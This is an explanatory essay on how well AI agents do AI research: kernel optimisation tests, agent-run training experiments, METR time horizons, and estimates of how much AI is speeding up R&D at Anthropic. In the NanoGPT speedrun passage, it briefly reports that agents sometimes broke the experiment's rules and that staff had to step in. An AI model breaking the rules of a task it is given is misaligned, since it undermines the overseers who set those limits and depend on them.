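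In 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone who took the four-hour test. Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours, but a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result. The original program took 147,734 clock cycles, according to documentation on Mintlify, so readers can convert Hume's figures into speedups.

| Model | Time allowed | Clock cycles | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
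| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One casual session | 1,790 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with better supporting software | Many hours | 1,363 | 108 |

Claude's casual session roughly matched the best person's two-hour result. The best human solution produced with unlimited time was still substantially faster than any of Claude's, but Anthropic has released much stronger models since Hume made that comparison.

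Opus 4.5 also stopped too early. Like most human candidates, it concluded that memory speed made further progress impossible. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick.

Hume next tried a problem based on a difficult kernel from real work, and Opus 4.5 solved that too. It failed only when Hume switched to puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set. Anthropic's engineers now spend more time on difficult debugging, systems design, and checking and simplifying Claude's code.

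### Agents that run experiments

In research, someone also has to decide what to try. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents could change the optimizer, its settings and the network's starting parameters. Their roughly 10,000 training runs took about 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $2 an hour. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

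The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The record depended on Contra-Muon, a variation on Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude Code found it only after people restarted the agent, because neither agent reliably checked for new entries. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

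Some of the agents' mistakes showed poor research taste. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the step size, so they may have rejected good ideas. They also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removals and readjustment saved Claude Code about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent a longer and less familiar problem. The agent had to improve an image-recognition network that compares whole feature maps (each records where a visual pattern appears) instead of positions in the image. It ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, from 69.7 to 96.6 per cent. Its first successful change produced about four-fifths of the gain.

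This resembles the finding that a few large ideas produced most of the progress in language models, but the agent's idea wasn't new. The agent added a feedforward layer, a standard part of a transformer that the starting network lacked. Progress soon slowed. In one stretch of 29 experiments, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. Results improved after people let the agent read research papers and change the code more freely. Later, on a much larger image collection, 18 attempts raised accuracy by just 0.26 points.

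The rules of the experiment partly caused this, because the agent kept a change only if accuracy improved at once and so could never pursue an idea that needed several changes before it worked. But the agent was also cautious apart from the rules. It repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another small variation. This was a single run with one agent, so other models or rules might give different results.

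### How much research AI did by late 2026

Newer models can work independently for much longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers.

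Real research is harder for AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, the job for which OpenAI credited 24 people on GPT-4, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code that runs finished models for users. Agents can write excellent kernels and still fail at this, probably because such code has to work with the rest of a large system. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks AI can complete. METR puts the length of task that AI completes half the time at 27 hours. OpenAI's figure is about a tenth of that, though the tasks and models differ.

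Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

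Simple arithmetic supports that caution. Suppose programming takes a share s of the work, and each result needs a fixed amount of code. Even if programming took no time at all, output could rise at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If programming took half of researchers' time, AI that did all of it instantly could only double their output, a limit that came up in the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher. For output to rise eightfold, programming would have to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, researchers now write more code for each result, for example because they test more ideas.

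After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Most of this came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

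The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, meaning AI speeding up the development of better AI), Luisa Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. That argument is weaker for innovations that benefit from scale, since the transformer's advantage kept growing for years as companies added compute.

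Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR (2026) had warned in February that such self-reports can be quite unreliable. But the twofold and 12-fold figures could both be roughly right if research also depends heavily on compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 12 times as much labour with the same chips gives only about 1.8 times the output.

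### One researcher with many agents

KernelSeek suggests that one person directing agents can do work that used to take a team. The people who guided the agent wrote none of the 13,800 lines of code in its kernels. Jeff Dean's claim of tenfold productivity at Discovery Loop also fits this view.

OpenAI's researchers value agents highly, but not as a replacement for everyone else. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's compute.

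A researcher with many agents is also expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 and $5.75 million. A lone inventor could direct agents in the same way, but few could afford so many. The gap between researchers was also growing. In a month, use had doubled at the 90th percentile and risen by 62 per cent at the median. However, these figures don't measure how much researchers discover with AI.

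### When judgement becomes scarce

If agents make programming cheap, research taste may become the main thing that distinguishes one researcher from another. How much it is worth depends on the cost of an experiment. Suppose there are 100 plausible ideas and five of them work. A researcher with perfect taste tests a good one first. Someone who chooses at random needs, on average,

(100 + 1) ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 17 tests

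to find one. If each test costs $7, like the speedrun entry that introduced Muon, perfect taste saves about $110. If each costs $1 million, it saves about $16 million. Agents may therefore make taste less important in small experiments, which they can run by the thousand, and more important at the frontier, where no one can afford to test everything.

So far, models seem to have less of this judgement than good researchers do. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the answer, whereas it may take years to learn whether a research direction is good.

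There is little direct evidence of how much taste varies between people, though Anthropic may have some. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a list of the internal Anthropic data METR saw, which included "attribution of progress to specific staff". Such records could show whether a few people produce most of a laboratory's advances, but they are confidential. They also would not separate the effect of taste from that of luck or of having more chips.

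Taste may also be easier to copy than people expect. The KernelSeek list contains 101 general questions, such as whether a supposed limit comes from the hardware or from the agent's own design. If agents can use these questions well, an expert's habit of asking them will be less valuable. But most of the questions came from public accounts of kernel work and have not yet guided an agent. Kernel questions also have quick, measurable answers, so they may be a poor model for choosing a research direction.

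### Groups of agents

Singer and Garzino Demo think their case for diverse groups of people applies equally to AI agents. Some agents in a group could pursue unlikely ideas while others checked results carefully, whereas one researcher would find it hard to do both. AI groups would also avoid the personal friction that makes it difficult for people with very different methods to work together.

The benefit depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. If each of n agents has a chance q of missing a good idea, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

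qⁿ

With q = 0.5 and five agents, this is about 3 per cent. If all five have the same blind spot, it is still 50 per cent.

This is why Singer and Garzino Demo don't think copies of one model are enough. Developers can make copies behave differently by adding randomness or giving them different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist. But the copies will share any gap in their training data. The deepest differences come from models with different data or designs. Singer and Garzino Demo also suggest keeping some groups separate, so that a cautious manager can't stop an unusual idea before anyone has developed it.

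The experiments with agents give this argument some support. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent always built on its current best design and never returned to an abandoned one, even when progress had stalled. A separate group working from another design might have done better. In one KernelSeek test, the search created several variations of a kernel in each round and raised its speed from 0.29 to 0.78 times that of FlashAttention-4, then stalled. All the variations changed the kernel, but the remaining delay came from the program that called it. Again, the agent found the cause only after a question from outside.

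But using different models may not be enough to produce the variety that Singer and Garzino Demo want. Claude Code and Codex run on models from different companies, but in the speedrun both ended up with similar combinations of Muon variants and SOAP, and finished within 20 steps of each other. They had read many of the same human entries and could use each other's earlier results. Someone would also have to keep the agents apart for longer or give them different starting points.

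A large group of agents also doesn't need a large human organisation. Prime Intellect rented models from two companies, and a single researcher could do the same. But each line of research needs its own experiments, so at frontier scale only a company with a great many chips could test such a group's ideas.
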